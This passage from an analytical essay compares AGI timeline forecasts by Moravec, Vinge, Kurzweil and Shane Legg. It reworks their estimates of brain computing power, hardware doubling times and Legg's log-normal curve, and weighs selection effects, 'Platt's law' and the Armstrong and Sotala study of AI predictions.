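Speed now grows without limit as the time t approaches the fixed moment T. The model shows how a runaway could happen if its assumptions kept holding as speed increased. It doesn't give a date, because Moravec chose his units to remove every constant, so T is not a calendar year. He had published his own dates in 1988 and 1998, before he wrote these equations, so he didn't need Vinge's idea to arrive at those dates.

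### Kurzweil's calculation

Kurzweil was estimating the brain's computing power several years before *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kurzweil (1992), in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, a column for *Library Journal*, counted the connections between neurons and assumed that all of them work at once:

10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections each × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

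Kurzweil neither mentioned Moravec nor scaled up from the retina. His figure is close to Merkle's synapse-based estimate of 10^16 operations per second, but this is partly luck. Merkle assumed ten times as many connections, each working a twentieth as fast, and the two differences mostly cancel out.

In the column, Kurzweil also estimated when a neural computer would match the brain. The Ricoh RN100, a computer built to simulate neurons, could process 128 million connections per second, about 150 million times slower than the brain. Kurzweil assumed that the number of computing elements and the speed of each would both double every 18 months, so a neural computer's power would quadruple in that time, or double every nine months. Closing the gap takes about 27 doublings, and he expected a personal neural computer to match the brain's speed in about 2012 and its memory in 2019.

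In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil used the same estimate of the brain's speed but assumed slower growth. He now expected the number of processors and their speed each to double every two years, so computing power would double every year. In 1997, $2,000 worth of neural computer chips could perform about 2 × 10^9 connection calculations per second. By his estimate, the brain was 10 million times faster, or a little over 23 doublings ahead. At one doubling a year from 1997, that gives 2020.

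He made a separate calculation for an ordinary personal computer, which gave 2025, because general-purpose computing costs more than the simple, repetitive work of simulating neural connections. The last machine in his table of historical computers, a Pentium II from 1998, did about 1.3 × 10^8 calculations per second for $1,000. Doubling that speed every year reproduces his 2025 date. He preferred 2020 as an estimate because he expected most computing to be neural by then.

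| | 1992 column | 1999 book, neural chips | 1999 book, ordinary PC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain (calculations per second) | 2 × 10^16 | 2 × 10^16 | 2 × 10^16 |
| Starting machine | 1.28 × 10^8, Ricoh RN100 | 2 × 10^9 for $2,000 in 1997 | 1.3 × 10^8 for $1,000 in 1998 |
| Doubling time | 9 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Doublings needed | 27 | 23 | 27 |
| Parity | 2012 | 2020 | 2025 |

Between 1992 and 1999, Kurzweil moved his date for matching the brain's speed eight years later, so parity was slightly further away in 1999 than in 1992. His figures suggest that hardware had improved more slowly than he expected. At the rate he assumed in 1992, a machine as powerful as the RN100 should have become about a hundred times faster by 1997, reaching 1.3 × 10^10 connections per second. The chips he described for that year reached about a sixth of that speed, though the comparison is rough because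 the two may not have cost the same. The only example he had given to support the faster rate was a new Ricoh machine twelve times as fast as the one from two years before.

Kurzweil's 1999 calculation also contains a small slip. He started with $2,000 worth of chips and ended with a $1,000 computer. Halving the price requires one more doubling, which would make the date 2021. He acknowledged that he might be "off by a year or two."

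Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing speed makes his date several years later than it would be with Moravec's. Kurzweil called his estimate "conservatively high" and wrote that others were lower by one to three orders of magnitude. Moravec's 10^14 is lower by a factor of 200, and using it in Kurzweil's calculation for neural chips would move parity with the brain from 2020 to about 2013. Moravec's 1988 estimate, in *Mind Children*, was lower still, at 10^13. When Kurzweil wrote, IBM was building a supercomputer that would do 10^13 calculations per second, which would match the brain by the *Mind Children* estimate but be 2,000 times slower by Kurzweil's.

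Yet Kurzweil expected supercomputers to match the human brain's computing power around 2010, almost the same date Moravec had predicted in 1988. Kurzweil's higher estimate of the brain's computing power requires about eleven more doublings, but he also assumed that computers would improve faster, which makes up the difference.

### How fast was computing growing?

Kurzweil based his estimate of yearly doubling on both theory and history. The theory is that chipmakers improve both the speed and the density of their circuits, and that a highly parallel machine benefits from both. For the history, he listed 49 machines built or designed since the nineteenth century, rated each by how long it took to do one addition, and converted prices into 1998 dollars. He concluded that computing per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every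 year by the late 1990s.

The first machine on the list is Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, which he designed in the 1830s and never completed. Kurzweil entered it under 1900 because he judged that people could have built it then. Including it makes little difference to the average doubling time, which is about 2.2 years from 1900 to 1998 with the Analytical Engine and about 2.3 years from 1908 to 1998 without it.

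The yearly doubling is less well supported, because the list contains only three machines after 1987: Pentium PCs from 1993, 1996 and 1998. Computing per dollar doubled every 11 or 12 months between the first and last of these. But the doubling time from any 1980s personal computer on the list to the 1998 Pentium is between 14 and 19 months. A doubling time of 18 months would move parity from 2020 to 2032 for neural chips, and from 2025 to about 2039 for an ordinary computer.

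Moravec also put the doubling time at about twelve months in the late 1990s, using his own chart. I wouldn't count this as much of a confirmation, because he and Kurzweil were both extending a few unusually fast years in the same industry. If those years were exceptional, both forecasts would be too early. But in 1999 neither could have known whether the fast growth would last, and Kurzweil chose the more cautious of the two assumptions he considered, rejecting the one that the doubling time would keep shrinking.

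### What Kurzweil took from Moravec

By 2005 Kurzweil was using Moravec's data as part of his evidence for the price trend. *The Singularity Is Near* plots calculations per second per $1,000 in two charts, *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm* and *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*. Kurzweil gave the same sixteen sources for both charts. Two are Moravec's *Mind Children* and the list of computers Moravec compiled for his later book. The others include museum websites, histories of computing and computer magazine articles.

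Sharing data on the speed and price of old computers matters less than sharing an estimate of the brain's computing power, because other people can look up the data, and Kurzweil had fourteen other sources for it. Moravec might have misjudged how to compare a mechanical calculator with a microprocessor, but such a mistake in the early entries would hardly affect the 1990s growth rate that the forecasts extend.

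Kurzweil says he had been studying technology trends since the 1980s, so he may have noticed this one without Moravec. His earlier writing partly supports his account. According to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, he wrote in *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) that computer memory cost a hundred-millionth of what it had cost in 1950. A fall of that size over forty years means the price halved every 18 months, the rate he still used for memory in 1999.

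In the 1992 column Kurzweil traced the growth of computing from the punched-card machines of the 1890 census through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors. He made recognisably the same argument in his later books. But the column appeared four years after Moravec's *Mind Children*, from which Vinge took the same kind of curve, and Kurzweil names no sources in it. He could have compiled the long history himself, learned it from Moravec, or both.

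The retina estimate is a clearer case of borrowing. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil scaled Moravec's figure for the retina up to the whole brain and got 10^14 calculations per second. He also used estimates from simulations of parts of the hearing system and of the cerebellum, and the full set ranged from 10^14 to 10^15. He chose 10^16 as a cautious working figure for matching what the brain does, and about 10^19 for copying a particular person's mind in detail.

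The other two estimates make Kurzweil less dependent on Moravec's knowledge of the retina, but they still involve the step that Moravec had called risky. They too begin with a small part of the nervous system and assume that the rest computes at a similar density. If the cortex does far more computing in the same space, as Sandberg suspected, all three estimates are too low.

Moravec's estimate had little effect on Kurzweil's date. Kurzweil had already published 2029 based on his count of synapses, and his new working figure of 10^16 is half the old one, a difference of only one doubling. He used Moravec's estimate mainly to reassure readers that his own was high enough. In his 1999 forecast, Kurzweil did not simply repeat Moravec's view of the brain.

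### From parity in 2020 to a Turing test in 2029

Moravec assumed that intelligence would closely follow the hardware, but Kurzweil allowed about another decade before a machine would pass the Turing test. That decade is his own addition, and it is the part of the forecast least supported by calculation. In an interview in Edge's *The Singularity*, he said that many observers accepted that the hardware would be ready within about twenty years, but that the software was more controversial.

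In 1992 he had explained that he expected the software to come partly from researchers continuing to work out, one by one, the methods behind the abilities that make up human intelligence, and partly from copying the design of the brain. Scanning parts of the brain would reveal how neurons connect in each region, and engineers could then build artificial networks on the same pattern. He pointed to a Synaptics chip that already imitated the layers of the retina. Scanning one person's whole brain would be harder, though he thought it would be easier if the person had recently died.

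These are reasons to think people could develop the software, but they don't show how long it would take. In the notes to *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil expected scans that destroy the brain to be feasible early in the twenty-first century. He expected sufficiently detailed scans of a living brain only by 2050, which may be long after 2029. His date therefore relied on destructive scanning, ordinary research, or both going well.

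The decade does make the forecast less sensitive to errors in the estimate of the brain's computing power. With yearly doubling, $1,000 would buy the computing power of about a thousand brains by 2029. If matching the brain took a thousand times more computing than Kurzweil thought, the hardware would still be ready by about 2030. But to meet the Turing test date, researchers would then have to develop the software on machines too slow to run it properly. Moravec had argued from his experience with robot vision that this is very hard.

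In *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, Kurzweil had expected a computer to pass the Turing test sometime between 2020 and 2070. His later date of 2029 is near the early end of that range. Greater optimism about hardware can't easily explain the change, since his estimate of the brain's computing power was the same in 1992 and 1999, and his date for hardware to match it moved later. If hardware matches the brain in 2020, the old range allows a lag of up to fifty years before a computer passes the test, while the new date allows about nine. Kurzweil must have become much more confident about the software, or at least more willing to name a single year.

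The book's format may partly explain why Kurzweil chose 2029. It came out in 1999 and has chapters on 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In the 2019 chapter, a $1,000 device roughly matches the computing power of a brain. In the 2029 chapter, machines claim to be conscious and most people believe them. 2029 is therefore the first year after parity that has its own chapter. Kurzweil's reasons for expecting a lag of about ten years would have fitted 2027 or 2032 just as well, and if the book had come out two years later, he might well have predicted 2031.

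## What did Legg take from Kurzweil, and what did he add?

Legg told TIME in 2023 that he had made his prediction more than two decades earlier, while working as a software engineer, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In a fuller account to Patel the same year, he said the book had convinced him that computing power and the world's supply of data would keep growing exponentially for decades. He did not mention Kurzweil's date for the Turing test or Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power.

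### From growth to a date

Legg built the rest of the argument around scalable algorithms, which keep improving as they receive more computing power and data. As both become more plentiful, such algorithms become more valuable, so more people will look for them. Finding one would make data and computers more valuable, which would attract more investment. Faster computers also make data more valuable, because a program can use more of it. Legg therefore thought researchers would very likely discover scalable algorithms.

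This gives a reason to expect progress but no date. To get a date, Legg extended the trends and estimated that during the 2020s researchers could train models on significantly more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. He expected big things to start happening then, which would eventually unlock AGI. In 2023 he thought AI had just reached this first step.

The argument doesn't require an estimate of the brain's operations per second. If the brain does a thousand times more computing than Moravec supposed, hardware parity comes ten doublings later, but the year when training data exceeds a lifetime's experience stays the same. The argument still depends partly on computing power, because a model has to be large enough to use all that data, and nobody knew in 2001 how large that was.

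Legg's argument also needs a number of its own, the amount of data a person takes in over a lifetime, and he gave Patel no figure for it. The total depends on what one counts. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 900 million words in eighty years, or about 4 × 10^10 bits at 50 bits a word. By Moravec's figures, one retina sends the brain about 10^7 detections a second. Over eighty years of sixteen-hour days, that is almost 2 × 10^16 bits at one bit per detection. The second total is about 400,000 times the first, a difference of more than eighteen doublings. If the available data doubled every year, a forecaster who counted only words would expect it to exceed a lifetime's data about eighteen years earlier than one who counted sight.

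"During the 2020s" is therefore less of a calculation than it sounds, unless Legg had settled on a way of counting. He also didn't estimate how long AGI would take after the crossing, so that lag is as loosely supported as the decade Kurzweil allowed for software.

### What he wrote before the outcome was known

By 2023 Legg had seen large language models succeed in much the way he described, by training on vast amounts of data. He might well remember best the part of his twenty-year-old argument that came true. His writing from 2008 to 2010 is a better guide to how he reasoned before that success, though he also wrote it about a decade after he first had the date.

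He began the 2009 post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, with hardware. For a talk at the Gatsby Unit, a centre for theoretical neuroscience in London, he had plotted the speed of the world's fastest computers over fifty years, as measured by LINPACK, a standard test in which a computer solves large sets of equations. IBM was due to finish a machine of 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s in a little over a year. He extended the curve to about 10^18 by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030, even allowing for some slowdown. (At the Singularity Summit the next year he apparently went further, since SmartData Collective reported him as expecting 10^20 by 2025 if exponential growth continued.)

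Legg also used the plot to check a premise he had borrowed from Kurzweil, that computing power grows double exponentially, meaning that the doubling time itself keeps shrinking. Legg had always been a bit sceptical of this. After assembling the figures himself and trying to correct for changes in how people measured speed, he saw some evidence for it, but he thought such growth unlikely to last much longer.

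Legg then concluded that computing power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore" and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. Faster machines would still help them search and let them use less efficient programs. But if computers were already close to fast enough in 2009, something other than hardware had to explain the sixteen years until 2025.

Legg looked to neuroscience and machine learning. He thought the brain resembled a sensible design for an AGI, and that scientists already understood one part of it, reinforcement learning, fairly well. In reinforcement learning, an animal or a program learns from rewards which actions to take. When Legg asked leading experts whether they would understand the brain's version within ten years, they said they already had a good idea of how it worked. In the comments, he argued that each such hint rules out many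 possible designs, so the space left to search shrinks exponentially.

Legg called the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, "the really tough nut to crack." He found it hard to say how much real progress anyone was making on it, and he suspected that neuroscientists working on it would be of little use to AGI for at least five years. He guessed that machine learning would solve the problem first, and that within ten years methods such as deep belief networks, an early form of deep learning, would be powerful enough to fill the role of the cortex in an AGI.

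That would put the main components in place by about 2019, leaving about six years to build an AGI from them. Legg didn't spell out this last step or give any reason in the post why it should take six years rather than three or fifteen.

Legg had made a similar argument in a public talk in London that October. According to Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, Legg assumed that by the early 2020s desktop computers would reach 10^15 FLOP/s, and that researchers would have powerful algorithms of the deep belief kind and understand reinforcement learning in the brain fairly well. Many groups would then be building brain-like AGIs. The more promising groups would get time on supercomputers a thousand times faster than their desktops, and a nearly human-level program might suddenly become far more intelligent. Legg offered this as a scenario to worry about. The curve he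 published two months later gave only about a 29% chance of human-level AGI by the end of 2023.

Legg didn't mention the growth of data in the December post, and it isn't among the assumptions that Wood lists. Soon afterwards, in *The Teenies* (Legg, 2010), a set of predictions for the new decade, he expected machine learning to become more important because of "ever increasing quantities of data, computer power, and better algorithms." But when he explained in the same post why more groups would start AGI projects from about 2015, he named faster computers, better algorithms and a better understanding of the brain. So he was citing data growth by 2010, well before large language models, but his argument relied on it much less than it did in 2023. His 2009 argument relied a good deal on neuroscience, which was no longer among the reasons he gave Patel for the date.

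### Where he parted from Kurzweil

Legg expected computers to improve much more slowly than Kurzweil did. In *The Teenies* he predicted that they would become about 50 times faster over the decade, which means doubling every 21 months. Kurzweil's yearly doubling would make them a thousand times faster in the same period. Legg was nervous even about his own prediction, because he foresaw major trouble with silicon chips towards the end of the decade.

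If Legg had calculated hardware parity from his own growth rate, he would not have got 2025. At his rate of one doubling every 21 months, desktop performance would rise from the 10^13 FLOP/s he gave for 2009 to Moravec's 10^14 around the end of 2015 and Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 in 2029.

Legg also had little hope of copying the brain, one of the ways Kurzweil expected the software to arrive. In a comment under the same post, he guessed that the hardware to simulate a system the size of the brain was 15 to 25 years away, or 2025 to 2035. Even then, he thought, scans would show how the neurons connect but not how strong the connections are. Since he gave 2025 as the most likely year for AGI, he must have expected researchers to design one before they could simulate a brain.

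Legg's confidence in general learning algorithms probably came more from his doctorate than from Kurzweil. His supervisor, Marcus Hutter, had defined AIXI, a theoretical agent that combines an ideal method of predicting what comes next in a sequence with a method of choosing actions that bring reward. Hutter proved that agents of this kind learn to behave optimally wherever a general agent can, but AIXI needs infinite computing power. Large language models also predict what comes next in a sequence, and in 2023 Legg told Patel that the theory had fitted events well. He argued that building an extremely good predictor solves much of the problem, and that adding search and a reward signal can then produce a powerful general agent.

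Legg was much more guarded in his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008). He wrote that the theory had yet to produce a practical algorithm that mainstream researchers used, and he proved that any computable and very general algorithm faces fundamental limits. He opened the last chapter by saying that his goal was not to argue "exactly when it will happen," but only that nobody could completely discount the possibility. There he compared the size and speed of brains and machines. A brain runs on 25 watts and a large supercomputer on 10 megawatts, and a wire on a chip carries signals about four million times faster than a nerve fibre. These figures suggest that machines could go well beyond human intelligence, but they don't indicate when.

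By the time of the London talk, a scaled-down version of AIXI had learned noughts and crosses, simple mazes and a simple form of Pac-Man, although nobody had programmed it to play them well. Its developers were moving on to draughts. This was a long way from human-level AGI, and Legg had by then been predicting 2025 for about ten years.

### 1999 or 2001?

Legg has given different years for when he first arrived at the date. In the December 2009 post he wrote that he had been predicting 2025 for the last ten years, and a year later he gave the starting year as 1999. He told Patel that he first formed these beliefs "around 2001", after reading Kurzweil. What he told TIME fits either year. In *Interview with Shane Legg*, Despres records that Legg worked as a database programmer for two and a half years after his master's degree, but gives no dates for the job.

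This is most likely a slip of memory. Kurzweil's book came out in 1999, so Legg could have read it that year and, in 2023, dated it two years too late. His earlier statements deserve more trust on the year because he made them only ten or eleven years after reading the book.

But if both dates are right, Legg was already predicting 2025 before he read the book. Kurzweil would then have supplied arguments for a date that Legg already had, perhaps from his own thinking, Moravec's books or other people who had read them. Legg doesn't credit Kurzweil with the prediction in either the 2009 post or the 2010 statement. The evidence that Kurzweil influenced him comes from what Legg said in 2023, though he had no obvious motive to invent it.

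### How 2025 became 2028

For those first ten years Legg predicted a single year, 2025. In 2009 he tried to turn the prediction into probabilities, which gave a mean of 2028, but he stressed that he had not become more pessimistic.

The log-normal curve he later named shows how far apart the most likely year and the mean can lie. Let μ be the average of the logarithm of the waiting time and σ its spread (the standard deviation). Then:

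mode = e^(μ − σ²)

median = e^μ

mean = e^(μ + σ²/2)

A more uncertain forecaster has a larger σ, which puts the mode, median and mean further apart. The mean divided by the mode is e^(3σ²/2), so the two numbers Legg published determine the whole curve. Counted from the start of 2010, the mode of 2025 is 15 years away and the mean of 2028 is 18. Their ratio is 1.2, so σ is about 0.35. The median is then 18 ÷ e^(σ²/2), or just under 17 years, which falls at the end of 2026 or the start of 2027.

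Legg's 90% region of 2018 to 2036 fits this curve well. It holds about 89% of the probability, with less than 2% before it and 9% after it, and is very nearly the shortest range that holds 90%. A range that left out 5% at each end would run from 2019 to 2040. The shortest range sits earlier because the curve is high in the early years and trails off slowly in the later ones. Legg's region therefore doesn't imply that AGI has only a 5% chance of arriving after 2036.

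Comparing Legg's 2028 with Kurzweil's 2029 therefore means comparing the average of a skewed probability distribution with a single year. TIME dates Legg's prediction of a 50% chance by 2028 to the period when he read Kurzweil, but Legg said in 2009 that his date in that earlier period was 2025. His later move to 2028 brought him three years closer to Kurzweil's date, and it came from describing his uncertainty more carefully, not from new evidence about AI.

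### An inherited year or a fresh conclusion?

Legg probably had the year first and found most of his reasons later. TIME reports that he took the prediction seriously enough to go back to university, where he began his doctorate in 2003. He had therefore settled on 2025 before learning nearly all of what he knew as a specialist in 2009. He wrote that he had encountered far more neuroscience in 2009 than ever before, but when he then tried to state his beliefs systematically, the most likely year was still 2025, as it had been for a decade.

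His reasons also changed more than his date did. In an undated interview with Despres, given after the thesis, he compared the AI of the time with the internet in 1988. He expected a boom around 2020, perhaps a market correction, and human-level AI in the mid-2020s. The internet boom came about a decade after 1988, so the comparison roughly matches his dates for AI, but it is unrelated to his arguments from the brain's reinforcement learning and from the amount of data in a human lifetime. Since all three arguments led him to the same year, it is natural to suspect that he fitted them to a year he already had in mind.

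On the other hand, Legg clearly didn't copy Kurzweil's forecast. His year was four years earlier than Kurzweil's and referred to a different event. He expected slower growth in computing, used no estimate of the brain's computing power and had little faith in brain scanning. (2025 does appear among Kurzweil's results, as the year when an ordinary personal computer would match the brain, but Legg has never connected his date with that calculation.)

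A forecaster can also keep the same date without being stubborn. If supercomputers kept improving about as fast as Legg expected, as they did between 2000 and 2009, their progress gave him no reason to change his mind. He also learned little from AGI not arriving by the end of 2011, because it had almost no chance of arriving that soon on his curve.

The two explanations differ on whether Legg's date would have moved if Kurzweil had named another year. Suppose Kurzweil had published the same charts and arguments but predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test in 2049. Legg inherited the date if he would then have said 2045, and worked it out himself from a borrowed premise if he would still have said 2025. Something in between seems most likely, since people who read an argument along with its conclusion rarely forget the conclusion while checking the argument.

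The best evidence that Legg calculated his date himself would be notes from around 1999 in which he estimated a lifetime's data, chose a growth rate and arrived at 2025. A record showing that he had the date before he opened Kurzweil's book would rule out that book as his source, though not Moravec's. It would also help to know of a forecast that he moved by several years when one of his inputs changed, since a calculated date should change with its inputs.

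Other people's forecasts could serve as a substitute. Tim Tyler, who commented on the 2009 post, had drawn a probability curve in October 2008 and found that he and Legg appeared to agree to the year. But Tyler had very probably come across both Kurzweil's and Moravec's dates, since he was drawing such curves in 2008 and reading Legg's blog, so the agreement does little to show that the premises themselves lead to the mid-2020s. A cleaner test would give the growth arguments to people who didn't know the literature, show each group a different year, and measure how far their answers followed that year.

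On the available evidence, Legg probably took the decade largely from his early reading, while his reasons for believing it became increasingly his own. His forecast still depends, like Kurzweil's, on computing getting cheaper. If that had stopped in 2005, scalable algorithms would have had little extra computing power to use, and both men would have been wrong. An error in the estimate of the brain's computing power would have affected Legg's date much less than Moravec's. Legg added most to Kurzweil's forecast with his judgement that machine learning would do the work of the cortex within about ten years, because that judgement came from research that hardly existed when Kurzweil wrote.

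## Do the dates really agree?

The four forecasts are further apart than their dates suggest because they are for different stages of the same process. Moravec's 2020s are for cheap hardware as powerful as a brain. Kurzweil's 2029 is for a machine that passes the Turing test, and Legg's 2025 or 2028 is for human-level AGI. Vinge's 2030 is the end of his range for superhuman intelligence. Someone who expects the hardware in 2028 agrees with someone who expects AGI in 2028 only if both think intelligence arrives as soon as the hardware does.

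### Comparing like with like

The table sorts the dates by event. Years in brackets show when Moravec gave each date, since he gave several.

| Event | Moravec | Vinge | Kurzweil | Legg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer matches the brain's computing power | Before 2010 (1988) | – | About 2010 | – |
| A $1,000 computer matches it | By 2030 (1988), the 2020s (1998) | – | 2020 or 2025 | – |
| A machine matches human intelligence | The 2030s (1993), 2038 (1998), 2040 (1999) | – | 2029 | Mode 2025, mean 2028 |
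| Intelligence well beyond human | Before 2050 (1999) | 2005–2030 | 2045 | – |

Moravec and Kurzweil agree closely on hardware. Both expected a supercomputer to match the brain around 2010 and a cheap computer to do so in the 2020s, although they started from very different estimates of the brain's computing power.

Kurzweil's and Legg's dates for a machine matching human intelligence are at most four years apart, and Moravec's is about ten years later than theirs. By the end of 1999, he expected a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities by 2040 and robots that surpass people before 2050. Part of the difference may come from his harder target, since a robot has to see, move and handle objects, while a machine can pass the Turing test by text alone.

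Vinge gave no separate date for human-level machines, but he wrote that if people can create human equivalence in a machine, they can construct more intelligent beings "shortly thereafter." This suggests that human-level AI would come only a little before superhuman AI, so his range for it is also roughly 2005 to 2030, with a midpoint around 2017.

Setting Vinge's 2030 beside Kurzweil's 2029 makes the two men look much closer than they were. The year 2030 was the latest date that would not have surprised Vinge, and he thought an earlier one more likely. He didn't say which years in the range he thought most likely, but if we treat them all as equally likely, the years from 2025 to 2030 get about a fifth of the probability.

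The forecasts are further apart on superhuman intelligence. Kurzweil expected the Singularity in 2045, sixteen years after he expected a machine to pass the Turing test. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) listed Kurzweil's and Moravec's books as examples of a "soft takeoff", in which the transition takes years and people might argue about when it began and ended. In his 1993 essay, Vinge had expected the change to be faster than any earlier technical revolution.

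The central dates for a machine with human-level intelligence run from about 2017 for Vinge to 2040 for Moravec, a spread of 23 years. That is arguably still quite narrow, given how many other answers people took seriously. When Vinge wrote, many respected the arguments of Roger Penrose and John Searle that machine minds were impractical, and other forecasters put AGI more than 75 years away. All four expected machines to match people within about the first four decades of this century, but they didn't agree on the late 2020s.

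### The dates that dropped from view

Moravec started with earlier dates than the ones he is best known for. In his 2004 account, he recalled thinking in 1974 that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could link a million microprocessors into a machine as powerful as the brain in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s he could see that nobody was going to fund it. He then thought an effort like that of the nuclear weapons laboratories could produce the necessary supercomputer in about twenty years, or around the end of the century. By the mid-1980s this seemed unlikely too.

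In *Mind Children*, Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer with the power of a brain before 2010. By the book's estimate of the brain's power, this prediction came true early, but human-level AI did not follow. Moravec noted that in 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that passed 10^13 operations per second, for about $6 million.

Kurzweil's 1999 book also contains a long list of predictions for 2019. He expected people to communicate routinely through three-dimensional displays in their glasses and contact lenses, most roads to have automated driving systems, and paper books to be rare. Volunteers later graded 105 of his statements about 2019 and judged about half of them outright false.

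Quoting only the dates that still look plausible can create agreement where there was none. Suppose an author's dates are scattered at random over the fifty years from 2001 to 2050, and we count him as agreeing if at least one falls in the six years from 2025 to 2030.

chance for an author with one date = 6 ÷ 50 = 12%

chance for an author with five dates = 1 − 0.88^5 = 47%

If four authors each gave one random date, they would all appear to agree on the late 2020s about once in 5,000 times. If each gave five random dates, they would appear to agree about once in 20 times, without having any more insight. Choosing the authors after seeing their dates makes agreement even easier to find. If fifty authors each gave one random date, we would expect about six to name the late 2020s.

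People also stop quoting a forecast as promising once its date passes without AGI, so the dates that remain start at about the present. In 2005, someone could have used the same authors to argue for a consensus around 2010. Moravec and Kurzweil both expected a supercomputer to match the brain by about then, Kurzweil predicted in a 1992 column that a personal neural computer would match the brain's speed in about 2012, and 2010 was within Vinge's range.

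Vinge's forecast can be dated to 2023 or to as late as 2030, depending on which part of his essay people use. Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of AI predictions, lists the forecast as having failed in 2023, quoting the phrase "within thirty years" but leaving out the range that ends in 2030. *Deep Dive* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the range but also treats the essay as a prediction for 2023. People who count Vinge among the late-2020s forecasters use the end of the range instead.

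This objection is much weaker against Kurzweil and Legg. Kurzweil made 2029 his main date for the Turing test and later bet money on it, and Legg wrote down 2025 and 2028 long before anyone could know whether they would look plausible. Kurzweil's failed predictions for 2019 are a reason to trust his judgement less, but they don't show that anyone picked 2029 afterwards. Moravec's dates from the 1970s depended on spending that never came, so they were not really failures. But he gave enough dates for enough events that one of them was likely to suit any list.

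### Is AI always a generation away?

The dates might also be close together because people tend to predict that AI is a generation away, and these authors wrote at about the same time. Charles Platt was pointing to this tendency when he told Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years.

Yudkowsky later made the remark into a general rule, which he calls Platt's law in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*: any forecast of strong AI will put it thirty years after the forecast. He argues that forecasters choose thirty years because it sounds reasonable, and that a calculation with enough adjustable figures can be made to produce it. Moravec's kind of calculation does leave room for this, since the figures that people could defend in 1999 give dates anywhere from 2012 to 2048.

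We can check the rule by counting the years from each statement to its date.

| Author | Stated in | Event and date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1974 | Brain-equivalent hardware by about 1984, with a crash programme | 10 |
| Moravec | 1988 | The same in a $10 million supercomputer, before 2010 | Up to 22 |
| Moravec | 1988 | The same in a $1,000 computer, by 2030 | Up to 42 |
| Moravec | 1998 | Humanlike performance, 2038 | 40 |
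| Vinge | 1993 | Superhuman intelligence within thirty years | Up to 30 |
| Vinge | 1993 | The same, 2005–2030 | 12–37, midpoint about 24 |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | Turing test, by 2029 | 30 |
| Legg | 1999 | Human-level AGI, 2025 | 26 |
| Legg | End of 2009 | Human-level AGI, mode 2025 and mean 2028 | 15 and 18 |

In *Biological Anchors* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander made a similar count and got 22 years for Moravec, 22 for Kurzweil and 30 for Vinge. He counted Kurzweil's 22 years from 2001 to 2023. The 2023 date is probably for hardware parity, since Kurzweil's date for the Turing test was always 2029.

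Someone who knew nothing about brains or computers and always answered "thirty years" would have said 2018 in 1988, 2023 in 1993 and 2029 in 1999. The last two answers match Vinge's thirty years and Kurzweil's date exactly, and the last is four years later than Legg's date. The first is twelve years off Moravec's date for a $1,000 computer. Always guessing thirty years could therefore account for three of the four dates about as well as the arguments given for them do.

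Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, looked for the habit in a much larger collection of predictions. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, had searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive.

Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He took the midpoint if the author gave a range, and the year itself if the author gave it a 50% chance. When a prediction was about partial or superintelligent AI and gave no other date, he used its date unchanged. He also had to judge whether phrases such as "within thirty years" meant a range or an end date. This can change the result by several years, since Vinge's forecast is 24 years ahead by the midpoint of his range and 30 by his phrase "within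 thirty years".

The predicted dates varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. Even so, 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) put AI 16 to 25 years away. If the predictions had been spread evenly over the next 75 years, about 13% would have fallen in any ten-year band. The study also found little support for the idea that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

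The collection has the same problem as the list of four, because it mixes predictions of different events. After Armstrong presented the results in a talk, *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), an audience member asked whether he had separated the predictions by their definition of AGI. He replied that he had not, because there were too few to divide up.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts gave nearly identical answers. Among experts, 21 of 62 predictions gave a date 16 to 25 years away, compared with 13 of 33 among non-experts. If expertise made no difference to the answer, we would have little reason to listen to Moravec or Legg in particular.

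That comparison was a mistake. Katja Grace, who works at AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, noticed that the published data did not divide people into experts and non-experts (*Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, 2016). She traced the division to labels for how each person had reached a prediction. Exactly 62 predictions had the label "expert authority", which seems to cover both experts who relied on intuition and non-experts who relied on experts. Experts who gave a model or an argument had been counted as "non-experts".

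Five people, including Kurzweil and Moravec, appeared on both sides of the comparison. These repeated entries made up only a little over 10% of the data, and Grace found about ten other obviously doubtful labels. But the error was large enough that the comparison shows very little about expertise. It does suggest, by accident, that predictions with stated reasons look much like predictions without them. Grace remarked that Kurzweil's date hardly depends on whether he happens to mention hardware trends.

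In a comment that Grace published with the correction, Armstrong divided the predictors into four groups and counted again, using a wider band of 10 to 25 years ahead.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The total is again 36%, but the band is 50% wider, so the new count shows less clustering than the old one. An even spread over 75 years would put 20% of predictions in a fifteen-year band. The clustering appears mainly among AGI researchers and futurists, the groups to which Legg and Kurzweil belong. Other AI researchers were only slightly above 20%. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", so the exact percentages don't mean much.

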